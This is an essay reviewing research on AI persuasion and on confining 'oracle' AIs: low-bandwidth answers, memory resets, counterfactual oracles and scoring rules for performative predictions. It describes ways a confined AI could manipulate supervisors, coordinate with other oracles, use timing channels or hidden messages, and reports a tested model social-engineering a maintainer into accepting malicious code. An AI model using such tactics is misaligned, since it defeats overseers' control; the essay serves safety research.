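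It is reassuring for elections that persuasion fades, because a campaign needs people to still agree on polling day. But a confined AI might need its supervisor to agree only once. If the decision is hard to reverse, such as granting network access, a later change of mind won't help.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the problem of a manipulative adviser because some choices in its experiment are clearly bad. The 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after talking to an AI assistant. One group had a neutral assistant, a second had an assistant with secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had an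 assistant with the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option 61% of the time with the secretly instructed assistant, 60% when it also had the tactics, and 28% with the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract gives 36% for the neutral assistant, which would make the gap smaller but still large. In the emotional decisions, people switched 42% of the time with the secretly instructed assistant, whether or not it had the tactics, and 13% with the neutral one.

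The list of tactics barely changed how many people switched, but it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial decisions, 29% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the secret aim. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful. Supervisors who learn to recognise flattery, false urgency and guilt trips may therefore catch clumsier manipulation but miss an assistant that simply recommends the wrong thing. However, the groups were small and the choices hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

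The people in this study had no reason to suspect their assistant, which the researchers had told to manipulate them. A model can also start influencing people without such instructions. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's own research, covering dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. It also describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which a model under test went outside its permitted task to solve a cybersecurity challenge. One of the methods it tried was using social engineering to get the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

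### Where are the effects outside the laboratory?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) found almost no signs of AI persuasion in politics, though one might expect them by now if AI systems can out-argue world champions. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those, 10–20% kept talking for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters texted. In OpenAI's first report on foreign influence campaigns, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

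The election results are weak evidence, because the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and a video isn't a conversation. The texting figures are more informative. They suggest that the chatbots had trouble getting voters to talk to them at all, which is also Tadepalli's explanation for the gap. People in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, and they may not hold their views strongly. Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful but not dramatic saving for a campaign.

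The best test so far is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet arguing moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, that is a change of about 1 percentage point for the quiet arguing and 21 for the open conversation.

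Kalla's result is consistent with the laboratory studies, since the open conversation was as persuasive as we would expect from them. It shows that the effect depends on people having the conversation, and most chatbot users rarely start one about economic policy.

Linch trusts real-world evidence more than experiments. He puts current systems somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and movements as well as winning arguments. But he thinks experiments may understate what the models can do. In one of OpenAI's own tests, arguments by its model GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of those on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the real forum, the accounts reached the 98th percentile. They also lied freely, for example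 by posing as a rape victim. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on ratings of the arguments and the second on minds actually changed. Still, ethical rules prevent most experimenters from testing an AI that lies like this.

A later article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), argues that the weak effects so far are not reassuring. To be superhumanly persuasive, an AI would only have to be clearly better than the best human politicians and diplomats in several important ways; it wouldn't need anything like hypnosis. Linch thinks it reasonably likely that an AI will reach this level soon, though he has since become somewhat less sure that this will happen before AI can do AI research by itself.

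Tadepalli and Linch disagree less about current systems than about what to expect next. If getting people's attention is the main obstacle to persuasion, better arguments won't help an AI much. But that obstacle may not last if an AI can also learn to get attention, by becoming someone's trusted friend or by changing what people think everyone else believes.

### Would trained supervisors do better?

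Laboratory persuasion effects fail to appear in elections mainly because political messages have to compete for attention. A confined AI doesn't, because its supervisors' job is to ask it questions and read the answers carefully. Laboratory results are therefore a better guide to their situation than election results. Kalla's quiet chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, but an oracle whose goal is to get more sensors could mention them in every answer about forecasts.

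*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a widely deployed AI could influence a decision-maker through allies, constituents and social media as well as directly. Confinement blocks most of these indirect routes, though a boxed AI that talks to three engineers can still influence each engineer through the other two.

The engineers would also know more about their subject than the participants in these experiments knew about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), though this compares members of the public with each other, not with specialists. Engineers can also test some claims themselves, which hardly anyone can do with a forecast about immigration policy. But an AI that knows more metallurgy than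 they do could make many claims they can't quickly test.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not help supervisors resist its influence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought of an AI as having a fixed position or no real opinion, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. A supervisor who lets a weak argument pass for that reason would be making the same mistake. It might help to have supervisors write down an objection to each recommendation, whether or not the AI reads it.

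Telling supervisors that this particular AI may try to mislead them is a stronger warning than a label. Participants in Sabour and colleagues' experiment had no such warning, so the results can't show how much one would help. It might not be enough, because a supervisor who expects some deception still has to work out which answers are deceptive. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen (2025) reports that AI systems are better than humans at deception.

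None of these experiments had people read and decide as a team, which is how most organisations would supervise a dangerous system. If a misleading answer has a 30% chance of convincing any one engineer, and three engineers judge it independently, there is less than a 3% chance that it convinces all of them. But their judgements may not be independent, because they all read the same answer. If it exploits a gap in their shared training, it may convince all three nearly as often as it convinces one. The 48% of opponents who changed sides in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did so alone, so that figure doesn't show how much a team would help.

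The AI's effect fades over time, which suggests that supervisors should wait before making an important decision, but one night may be too short. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes right after the conversation and not again until months later. Linch mentions a 2024 experiment in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. If a night's delay helps, it may do so mainly by giving supervisors time to check the claims and consult someone who hasn't read them. Supervisors who use the system every day would also encounter new arguments before the effect of the old ones faded. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated exposure among the questions for future research, and Kalla's eight-week study addresses it only for arguments made in passing.

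Long contact can also build trust. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots and human "scammers" spent a week texting 22 people who didn't know what the study was about, then asked them to download an app or play an online game. The chatbots did better than the humans by some measures. However, the sample is very small, and the chatbots passed as people, which a confined AI could not do.

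However, people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with its users more or less strongly, for instance by gradually disclosing more about itself. Gausen reports that in the Institute's month-long studies, people came to want the AI's company more while enjoying it less, and that moderate relationship-seeking produced the strongest attachment. An organisation that surveys its supervisors on how much they like the system could therefore see scores fall and wrongly conclude that the supervisors were not becoming attached.

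## Does restricting what the AI says and knows reduce its influence?

An AI that can only pick an answer from a short list cannot argue, flatter or talk about itself. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of this design, which they call a low-bandwidth oracle, the supervisors write a list of permitted answers and the oracle chooses one. In the strictest version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The slowed AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment could still argue in its short replies, but a one-word answer contains no argument, so its influence depends on what supervisors do with the information.

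Armstrong and O'Rourke pessimistically assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape more than anything else, and that at least one possible message would get it out. The design is safe only if the list of allowed answers contains no such message and the reward is episodic, with each answer scored on its own.

Supervisors can read a list of 32 alloys and consider what they would do with each one. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. But this length depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless if supervisors asked whether an alloy will crack, but could be disastrous if they asked whether to connect the AI to the internet.

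A fixed list also guards against flaws in terminal programs that let displayed text run commands on the reader's computer. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of slides on confining advanced AI, gives examples of such flaws. An oracle with a fixed list can send just a number from 1 to 32, and separate software can print the matching words. The slides describe asking a few multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy and list it among the expensive strategies.

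### Counting the bits

A choice from 32 answers carries five bits. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry twenty bits, which allows 1,048,576 combinations. Nobody could think through the consequences of every combination in advance, even if each answer looks harmless on its own.

A count of the AI's possible answers has to include everything the AI can vary. If it may decline to answer a yes-or-no question, silence is a third option. If it can reply at any second within ten minutes, the choice among 600 moments adds more than nine bits to a one-bit answer. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, closes this timing channel with a filter that accepts messages during the first ten minutes and always reports the result at exactly ten minutes. A fixed answer time does not limit the answer's content. *Trident* (2026), a security design for AI agents that read untrusted text such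 as email, counts both short answers and failed queries against a budget of bits, so that *n* bits let an attacker choose among at most 2^*n* observable courses of action.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show that answers that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose supervisors are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle sends one of 32 messages that are safe on their own, but the supervisors read one of 1,024 combinations. If one combination would lead to the release of both oracles, each could supply its half. The oracles might not need to communicate if each can predict what the other will do.

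Supervisors can verify the first oracle's answer, give that oracle its reward and shut it down before asking the second. The first oracle then can't earn anything by sending a wrong half that becomes useful only when the second half arrives. This protection fails if the supervisors can't judge the first half until they have both.

This makes some questions much more suitable than others. An engineer could ask which of 32 metals to use, test the answer, and then ask which of 32 coatings to put on it. But if she numbers 1,024 finished alloys in binary and asks for the first five digits of the best one's number, she has no obvious way to check the answer without finding the best alloy herself.

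### When naming an answer makes it right

The low-bandwidth oracle's supervisors always read its answer, so it can still make self-fulfilling predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. They score the oracle's answer *o* with

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's final rank. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

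Suppose the shares of companies A, B and C would rise by 5%, 3% and 2% if the oracle said nothing. If naming a company attracts enough buyers to add one percentage point, the oracle can correctly predict which will rise the most only by naming A, because naming B would raise its gain to just 4%. But if naming a company adds four points, B would reach 7% or C would reach 6%, so either would beat A. The oracle would then be right whichever company it named, and the supervisors would have let it decide which one rises the most.

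Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving an answer doesn't change which answer is best. In symbols, the condition is

argmax over *o*′ in *L* of E(*R*(*o*′) | *o* = ∅) = argmax over *o*′ in *L* of E(*R*(*o*′)).

E means the expected value, argmax means the answer that makes it largest, and ∅ is a blank answer. The left side gives the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side gives the answer that scores best when people read it. With the one-point effect, both sides give A. With the four-point effect, the left side still gives A but the right side gives all three companies, so the question fails the test.

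To apply this test, supervisors have to know roughly how people will react to each answer. They can be fairly confident that an alloy's strength won't depend on what the oracle says about it. But they would often have to guess how an answer about share prices, elections or staff departures would affect the outcome. The alternative is a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

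A funder who asks an oracle which research project to support, and then funds only that one, has nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose also funding a second project chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

Suppose a foundation has ten proposals that its judges would score 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 after a year. If the oracle picks the best one, the random rival scores 5 on average, so the oracle's pick leads by an average of 5 points. If it picks the second best, the average lead is about 3.9 points. Picking the best proposal therefore earns the highest average reward, even though the oracle doesn't know which rival it will face. The foundation has to pay for a second project and wait a year, during which it can't ask the oracle anything else, because the reward must be settled before the next question.

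Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask such oracles, and used a version of this method with a million possible AI safety projects. Choosing one of them takes about twenty bits, the same as twenty yes-or-no answers. That is still much less information than a paragraph of text, but the supervisors can no longer check that every permitted answer is safe, because no foundation could read a million proposals closely enough.

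The judges' scores can be subjective, which helps when nobody can define success in advance. But an oracle rewarded this way should choose the project that will most impress the judges in a year's time, which may not be the best one. Hiding which project the oracle recommended would stop judges from favouring its choice, but it wouldn't help if the project impressed them mainly through its presentations.

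### What a reset can prevent

Supervisors can wipe the AI's memory after each answer. It then can't learn from their reactions which arguments work on them, or remember a plan from one question to the next. But copies that reason in the same way may be able to follow the same plan without remembering it.

A reset also has to clear every component that stores information. *The AGI Containment Problem* mentions malware that stays in a graphics processor through a restart, and other malware that hides in the controller of a hard disk or USB device. Restoring the AI's software wouldn't remove a message stored there.

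*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that resets can reduce an AI's incentive to make people dependent on it. The model tracks reliance, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, the AI gives either its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. Its reward is the person's approval, and people who rely on it more also approve of it more.

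In Oberman's example, the oracle loses 0.1 in approval when it sends a message that builds reliance. If the person doesn't yet rely on it at all, the message raises reliance by 0.01, which gains the oracle an extra 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. The first such message gains back about 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is too little to justify sending it, but about 0.102 over 16 rounds, which is enough. Adding one round therefore changes the oracle's best strategy from simply answering to building reliance.

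Nobody knows these numbers for a real system, so supervisors can't calculate a safe session length. The example still shows why resets might work. The oracle gives up some approval now to get more later, and the reset ends the session before it can get more.

Oberman also shows that a reset leaves some problems unsolved. A person may start each session already trusting the oracle, or come to trust it quickly within one session. The reset doesn't reverse the results of advice people have already followed, or restore skills they have lost through disuse. The model also assumes that reliance returns to a fixed level after each reset, but in practice the engineer still remembers earlier sessions and may trust today's answer because last month's was right.

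The other safeguard in Oberman's model is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't change. For example, an organisation might require its engineers to make most decisions without consulting the oracle. This limits how much control they can lose, but the cap may have to be very low. With the same 5% discount, Oberman's general formula shows that a 1% cap limits the loss to at most a fifth of what people could have achieved alone. At a 5% cap, the formula gives no guarantee, although the actual loss could be much smaller. A cap also reduces the influence of good advice. A one-off check at launch can't replace it, because reliance can grow afterwards.

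### Keeping the AI ignorant of people

Supervisors can also restrict what the AI knows. An AI that knows a lot about metals and almost nothing about people would struggle to work out which answer would mislead an engineer. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that researchers should put more effort into systems that know little about people. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about how people think, behave or judge, including a model that predicts what people will approve.

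Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking the AI's work. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its transport network. The supervisors first test it on an invented city, and the designs look good and come with persuasive evidence. If the AI knows about transport but not about people, the supervisors' good impression of a design is strong evidence that the design is good. But if the AI can predict what the supervisors will approve, it may have designed the network partly to pass their inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become weaker evidence of what the student knows.

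Keeping the AI ignorant doesn't completely remove this problem. If supervisors reject every design they can see is flawed and adjust the AI each time, they may eventually select a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when supervisors inspect and adjust the system, whereas an AI with a human model can use that model all the time.

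Another concern is mistakes in building the AI. A system that can predict which errors people will overlook already has most of what it needs to exploit them, so a small mistake in its goals could lead it to manipulate people. The same mistake in a system that knows only about metals would probably do less harm and be easier to notice.

Developers can limit what an AI learns about people in several ways. They can restrict it to a technical task, as with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and needs no knowledge of the biologists who use it. They can leave human writing and personal data out of its training. Or they can train it in a simulated world, which Kumar and Garrabrant think is much less likely to lead an AI to model humans than training on text and video made by people.

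None of these methods completely prevents the AI from learning about people. A simulated world must resemble ours for the AI's answers about alloys to be correct here, and a capable AI might infer something about its makers from what they chose to simulate. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them. The transport problem reveals more, because the AI can't design a good network without knowing where people want to go.

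Many of the questions supervisors most want to ask are about people. An oracle that doesn't understand people can't predict which policy voters will accept or explain why a research group is losing staff. The funding method also relies on the oracle to predict what the judges will think in a year, so a foundation that uses it can't keep the oracle ignorant of human judgement.

Even for technical questions, somebody has to state exactly what counts as a good answer, and people usually leave out things they care about. An AI that models people might fill the gaps correctly. Supervisors may also want to give feedback on how the AI reasons, which could make it safer but would teach it what they look for. I expect it is better to keep the AI ignorant of people when it works on protein structures, where experiments can check the result, and to supervise it more closely when people have to judge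 the work.

The strongest public models learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they can't have this kind of ignorance. Supervisors can still withhold facts about a particular case. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this choice for a doctor who consults an AI that may be helpful or hostile. The doctor knows what share of patients need a treatment and decides which other facts about them the AI may use. Treating a patient who needs it earns one point, treating one who doesn't loses one, and leaving a patient untreated scores zero.

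Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives a fact that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an honest AI reports this, for an average score of +0.4. A hostile AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. This matches the known total of 40%, so the doctor can't detect the lie and treats the larger group, for an average score of −0.6.

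The doctor can limit the damage by revealing less to the AI. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can distinguish only a group containing 1% of them, it can cause the doctor to mistreat at most that 1%. It can't make the doctor treat the other 99%, because the doctor would do so only if at least half of them needed treatment, which contradicts the known total. But an honest AI can also help only that 1%. Withholding information, much like capping reliance, therefore reduces both the possible harm and the possible benefit.

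### Can "yes" and "no" still steer people?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) raise the objection that even yes-or-no answers can steer what people develop. Suppose a team designing a furnace consults an oracle on twenty design choices with two options each. Each answer is one word, but together they select one of about a million designs. If the oracle prefers one of these, it may be able to get it without making an argument. Restricting the number of bits limits how precisely the AI can choose between outcomes, but not how much the outcomes matter, since a one-bit answer can determine whether operators restart a reactor.

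The forum post *A Proof Against Oracle AI* (2020) tries to prove this objection. It describes an oracle that answers truthfully until people trust it, and then works out a procedure for achieving its own goal. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, which a series of yes-or-no answers can spell out. The post concludes that the oracle could eventually lead people to carry out the procedure.

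Yes-or-no answers can spell out a procedure only if people ask for it, with questions such as "Is the first bit 1?", and then follow the result. Supervisors are unlikely to do this by accident, but they might do it on purpose if they wanted a computer program and the rules allowed only yes-or-no answers. After 4,000 questions, they would have a 500-character text that nobody had approved in advance. Rules that limit each answer therefore also need to limit the total number of answers.

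The argument also depends on the oracle pursuing one goal across many questions. Episodic rewards are meant to remove the motive to do this, and resets make it harder. Supervisors can also write all their questions in advance so that no answer affects what they ask next, but then they can't follow up on surprising answers.

Testing the answers helps too. If the furnace team can independently settle fifteen of its twenty choices, the oracle controls only the other five, which leaves 32 possible designs instead of about a million. But if a test only checks whether a design works, the oracle can still pick the one it prefers from those that do.

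Christiano's scheme was meant to stop the AI from choosing which valid proof the supervisors receive. The AI has to send a mathematical proof to an automatic checker, which tells the supervisors only whether the proof is valid. They first find the length of the shortest proof, then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0, and continue one digit at a time. Suppose the only valid proofs are 011 and 101. An honest AI would say that a proof begins with 0, none begins with 00, and one begins with 01, which leads to 011. The supervisors always end up with the first valid proof of that length in numerical order, so the AI can't choose one that contains a hidden message.

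However, an AI that prefers 101 can pretend it couldn't find a proof beginning with 0. The checker can confirm a "yes", because the AI has to supply a proof, but it can't confirm a "no". Christiano planned to deter this by punishing every failure and using a new AI for each question. But an AI might accept the punishment if it expected a later AI to escape and reward it. After readers raised objections of this kind, Christiano added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

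## Can an AI be rewarded for accuracy without gaining from its influence?

Short answers and resets limit what an oracle can do with its influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can instead give answers of any length, but it is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing from its readers' reactions.

Suppose a firm wants an oracle to predict a supplier's profit next quarter. The oracle writes down a number, and a random device hides it with a small probability, such as 1%. Usually the number isn't hidden, and the system gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before anyone reads the number. If the device does hide the number, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, nobody ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the supplier to publish its accounts, then sets the reward according to how close the prediction was to the actual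 profit.

The oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether people will read its answer. If it could tell that they would, it would have no reason to give a good answer, because every answer would receive zero reward. As long as any answer might be scored, accuracy increases the oracle's expected reward. Persuading people to release it does not, because the reward is already fixed at zero whenever people read the answer.

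### Why the best answer is honest

The automatic system needs a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they expect. If *F* is the quantity in question and *o* is the oracle's answer, the expected value of the score *S*(*F*, *o*) is highest when *o* = E(*F*), the expected value of *F*. Negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is one such rule. Suppose the profit will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability. An answer of 6 always misses by 2, for an average score of −4. An answer of 8 is right half the time and misses by 4 the other half, for an average of −8.

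The counterfactual oracle's reward is

*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if the erasure event E happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by E(*S*(*F*, *o*) | E), the expected score when an erasure happens. The answer can't change the first number, because the random device fixes it. Nor can it change *F* during an erasure, because nobody reads it. The oracle can only improve its accuracy, so its best answer is *o* = E(*F* | E), the expected profit if nobody reads the prediction.

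This design doesn't limit bandwidth. Supervisors can ask a hundred questions at once and add up the scores. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how probable it is, using a scoring rule that rewards the oracle for picking an outcome it can be confident about.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small counterfactual oracle on 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody read a prediction. When people do read one, investors and customers react to it. The company then earns 70% of what it would have earned, plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would have earned 6, this gives

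profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × prediction = 4.2 + 0.6 × prediction.

Publishing a prediction of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. The only published prediction that comes true is 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle penalized for squared error on published predictions would therefore do best to predict 10.5, which is 75% more than the company would have earned without a published prediction.

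The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its input identified a company, its output was a predicted profit, and it learned only from erasures, when its prediction went unread. During training, its squared error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on published predictions did not. Even a network that predicted every unread profit perfectly would have an average squared error of about 19 on the published ones, equivalent to missing each profit by about 4.4.

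The network was far too simple to plan anything, so the experiment can't show whether the design would restrain a manipulative oracle. It does show that when the design works, supervisors get a correct answer to a slightly different question from the one they probably had in mind.

### What the supervisors give up

A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose answers a machine can score without anyone having read them. For example, if supervisors ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. This requirement rules out almost all tutoring, because a lesson that nobody reads has no effect that a machine could score.

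Erasing answers also has practical drawbacks. At an erasure rate of 1%, one question in a hundred goes unanswered, and because only erased answers are scored, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers to learn a subject must wait for about 100,000 questions. Supervisors can't exempt urgent questions from erasure, because an oracle that recognised an urgent question could then predict that its answer would not be rewarded.

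Predictions of what would happen if no one read them are well suited to warnings. Suppose the oracle predicts forty furnace failures this winter, so engineers repair the furnaces and only three fail. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want to use the predictions to keep them from coming true. But the oracle hasn't told the engineers whether the repairs will work, and they can't judge its accuracy by counting failures, because an accurate warning will look wrong if the repairs succeed.

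Asking a second oracle after the first one's answer is erased can bring back the influence that the erasure was meant to remove. People then read the second oracle's prediction, so the first oracle will forecast the effects of that prediction. Suppose two oracles serve as each other's backup for the company that would have earned 6. The first oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's, and the second's is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the first's, which is possible only if both predict 10.5. The prediction is again self-fulfilling, even though neither oracle is ever rewarded when its own answer is read. To avoid this, supervisors have to leave the question unanswered when an erasure happens.

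### Which incentive disappears

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show what affects what in a decision. An oracle's diagram consists of the question, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proved that, once irrelevant information is removed from the diagram, an AI can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. The AI can act on the incentive only if a chain also leads from its answer to that thing.

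An ordinary oracle has both, so it can profit from a self-fulfilling prediction, such as a bankruptcy forecast that scares off a company's investors. The counterfactual oracle always lacks one of the two arrows:

| Arrangement | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, people read the answer | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, erasure | No | Yes |

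The oracle is rewarded only when its answer is erased before anyone reads it, so it has no incentive to change the world through the answers people do read. It does have an incentive during an erasure, but no means, because nobody sees the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents this design as two parallel worlds, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does, and only the second leads to the reward.

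These diagrams can mislead if they leave out an arrow. During an erasure, the answer still reaches the scoring program. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario* can make the game run arbitrary code. If the text of an answer could do the same to the scoring program, the oracle would have both an incentive and a means to manipulate its score. A program that accepts only a number from 0 to 100 and takes the true profit from a fixed source is much harder to attack than one that reads paragraphs.

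Holtman proposes a version in which no answer has to be withheld. It requires an oracle that chooses its answers using a learned model of the world. The designers alter this model so that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would score best in the altered model, then displays it in the real world, where everyone can read it.

It is hard to learn what people do after seeing a blank screen if no real screen is ever blank. Holtman suggests using occasions when people asked about something else, since they learn no more about a bank's future from an answer about copper prices than from a blank screen. But without real erasures, supervisors can also never compare a prediction with what happened when nobody read it, so they have to trust the altered model about that case.

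### Scoring predictions that people do read

Supervisors often want to know what will happen after they read the AI's answer. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether a better scoring rule could make an oracle predict this honestly. They call a prediction performative if it can influence the outcome, and honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have heard it.

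Their example is a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability *p*, the actual probability becomes

*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9).

Announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because each produces the probability it states. Suppose the AI's penalty is the squared difference between its announced probability and the result, which counts as 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. The formula then gives these expected penalties:

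| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability after the announcement | Expected penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the outcome so predictable that the AI gains more from the predictability than it loses from the error. Proper scoring rules give better average scores for predictable events. This normally doesn't matter because forecasters can't control the events, but a performative forecaster has some control because its forecasts influence what happens.

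Scoring rules that give an oracle the same incentives when nobody reads its answer can give it very different incentives when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a family of proper rules that includes 2*Fo* − *o*², which differs from −(*F* − *o*)² only by *F*². An oracle can't affect *F*² if nobody reads its answer. But if people do read it, and the company is again the one that would have earned 6, then under 2*Fo* − *o*² a prediction of 10.5 comes true and scores about 110, while a prediction of 20 produces a profit of only 16.2 yet scores 248. This rule rewards the oracle for making predictions that raise profits, even when those predictions are wrong.

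Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no choice of rule fully solves the problem. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations with just one honest prediction in which another prediction scores better. If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some rules bring the best-scoring prediction as close to honesty as supervisors like. But these rules need wildly uneven stakes, such as paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, even this is impossible. (For yes-or-no predictions, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.)

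Changing how the AI learns works better than changing the rule. In one method, the AI makes a prediction, people react, and the AI then learns to predict the resulting outcome as if its next prediction could not change that outcome. In the company example, repeating this gives predictions of 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on, approaching 10.5. The final prediction is honest, and the AI never picks an outcome because it is easy to predict. However, no one else picks the outcome either, and it can depend on where training started. In the bank example, a first announcement of 55% drifts down to 10%, while one of 65% drifts up to 90%.

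### Asking about each option separately

A forecast of many Covid cases may lead officials to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. In this example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), there may be no single forecast that would come true. A forecast of "many cases without distancing, few with it" can be right whatever the officials decide, provided that the forecast affects the number of cases only through their decision.

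The oracle can still manipulate people by influencing which option they choose. Suppose alloy A has a 50% chance of surviving a test and alloy B has a 25% chance, and an engineer will test whichever looks better. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, she tests A, and the oracle's expected squared-error penalty is 0.25. If it reports B honestly but claims that A has only a 20% chance, she tests B, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The lie about A goes undetected because she never tests A.

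Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, solves this by making two predictors compete. Each one's reward is its own score minus the other's, so neither gains by steering the engineer towards an easy prediction, which would raise both scores equally. Suppose both claim that alloy A has a 20% chance. If one switches to the true 50%, and the engineer believes the more favourable prediction for each alloy, she tests A. The honest predictor's expected penalty is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one comes out 0.09 ahead. Hudson proves that a scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead people to their best option only if it makes the predictors compete in this way.

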